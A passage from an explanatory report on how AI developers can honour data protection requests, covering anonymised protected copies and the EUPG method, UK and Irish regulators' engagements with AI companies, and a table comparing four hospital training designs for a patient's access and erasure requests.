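After step 4, her data can affect the model only through the protected copy. Further training can't weaken the guarantee on that copy, and the method works for any type of model. The production model has no such protection until a request arrives, so the method doesn't help people who never make a request.

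The developer can make the protected copy using probabilistic k-anonymity, which limits the chance of linking a known person to the right record to at most 1/k. The developer puts similar people in groups of at least k and shuffles identifying details, such as age, postcode and occupation, within each group, leaving the diagnoses in place. With k = 10, a neighbour who finds the row with the beekeeper's details has at most a one-in-ten chance that the diagnosis in it came from her record. But if everyone in her group was in hospital for alcohol misuse, he still learns that she was too.

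The other version adds differentially private noise to each value in the table. The values in a record are usually correlated, so they have to share one ε. Suppose a record has ten values and a total ε of 1, which leaves 0.1 for each. For ages between 0 and 100, the standard method would add noise with an average size of 100/0.1 = 1,000 years. Useful data therefore requires a much larger ε or far fewer columns.

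Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues tested EUPG on four datasets of tables and images, using neural networks and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. They report that it balanced accuracy, speed and forgetting better than the other methods that offer guarantees, and needed much less computing and storage than exact unlearning. They did not test it on a language model, and free text has no columns to shuffle. EUPG also relies on the view that anonymising someone's data satisfies the right to erasure, which European regulators have not clearly endorsed.

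The hospital has little need for EUPG anyway, because it can remove the patient's data exactly by repeating its fine-tuning from a public model without that data. EUPG suits a developer that has no public model to start from, such as an insurer that trains on its own claims tables.

### What regulators have obtained from developers

Few developers appear to have planned for later requests. The ICO published its *Response to the consultation series on generative AI* in 2024, after a five-part consultation. *Artificial intelligence*, by the law firm Osborne Clarke, reports the regulator's concern that developers were often ignoring people's requests and too often building systems that could not answer them.

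On 8 October 2026 the ICO announced that ten developers had changed their practices or promised to: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The changes include stronger mechanisms for people to exercise their rights, according to DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026). According to Poireault's *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (2026), the ICO says developers must, among other things, enable people to exercise their rights, and it is monitoring their progress.

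Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* gives more modest examples. Anthropic has updated its privacy policy for non-users to explain why it processes their data at each stage of development. Apple will add details of its purposes, safety measures and exclusion filters to its documents. These changes would help the patient understand why a company trains on data like hers, but not find out whether it has her notes.

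The ICO acknowledges that current training practices are hard to reconcile with data protection law, and it has raised the matter with the government. According to *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* (Heaton, 2026), the regulator also accepts that removing a person's details from a model already trained on them is still an open problem.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the largest technology companies for the whole EU because their European headquarters are in Ireland. Its report *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026) covers its work with AI developers from 2021 to 2025. Much of that work is voluntary and takes place before a product launches, when the regulator can still influence the design. The report's observations on AI include a chapter on the right to object but none on access or erasure. That emphasis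 makes sense before launch, when it is still easy to leave a person's data out of training.

The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (4 December 2026) reports that several companies had planned to train models on private messages that AI agents read for their users, and that the regulator obtained commitments that they won't. Several also promised not to train on special category data, which includes health data. The statement reminds people that they can opt out of training. But someone who emails a friend usually doesn't know that the friend has connected an agent to the mailbox, so neither a waiting period nor an opt-out list would have protected her. The only effective safeguard in such cases is to keep the data out of training.

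### Four designs compared

The table shows how four designs handle the patient's requests. In each, the hospital itself trains on the notes and records which version of the data it used. "Key destroyed" means that it deleted the codes as well as the key. The grouped design has 20 shards. The private training design keeps the key and has a patient-level guarantee with a small ε.

| Design | Copy of her data | Deletion from the training set | Confirmation that the model used it | Removal from the model |
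|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key kept | All notes under her code | All notes under her code | Yes, from the hospital's records | Full retraining, or repeating the fine-tuning |
| Key destroyed | Only notes that match text she supplies | Only notes that match text she supplies | Yes if a note matches; otherwise only "possibly" | Retraining removes only the notes found |
| Key kept, records grouped | All notes under her code | All notes under her code | Yes, from the hospital's records | Retraining one shard, about 5% of the full cost |
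| Private training | All notes under her code | All notes under her code | Yes, from the hospital's records, but not by testing the model | Little left to remove, at a cost in accuracy for everyone |
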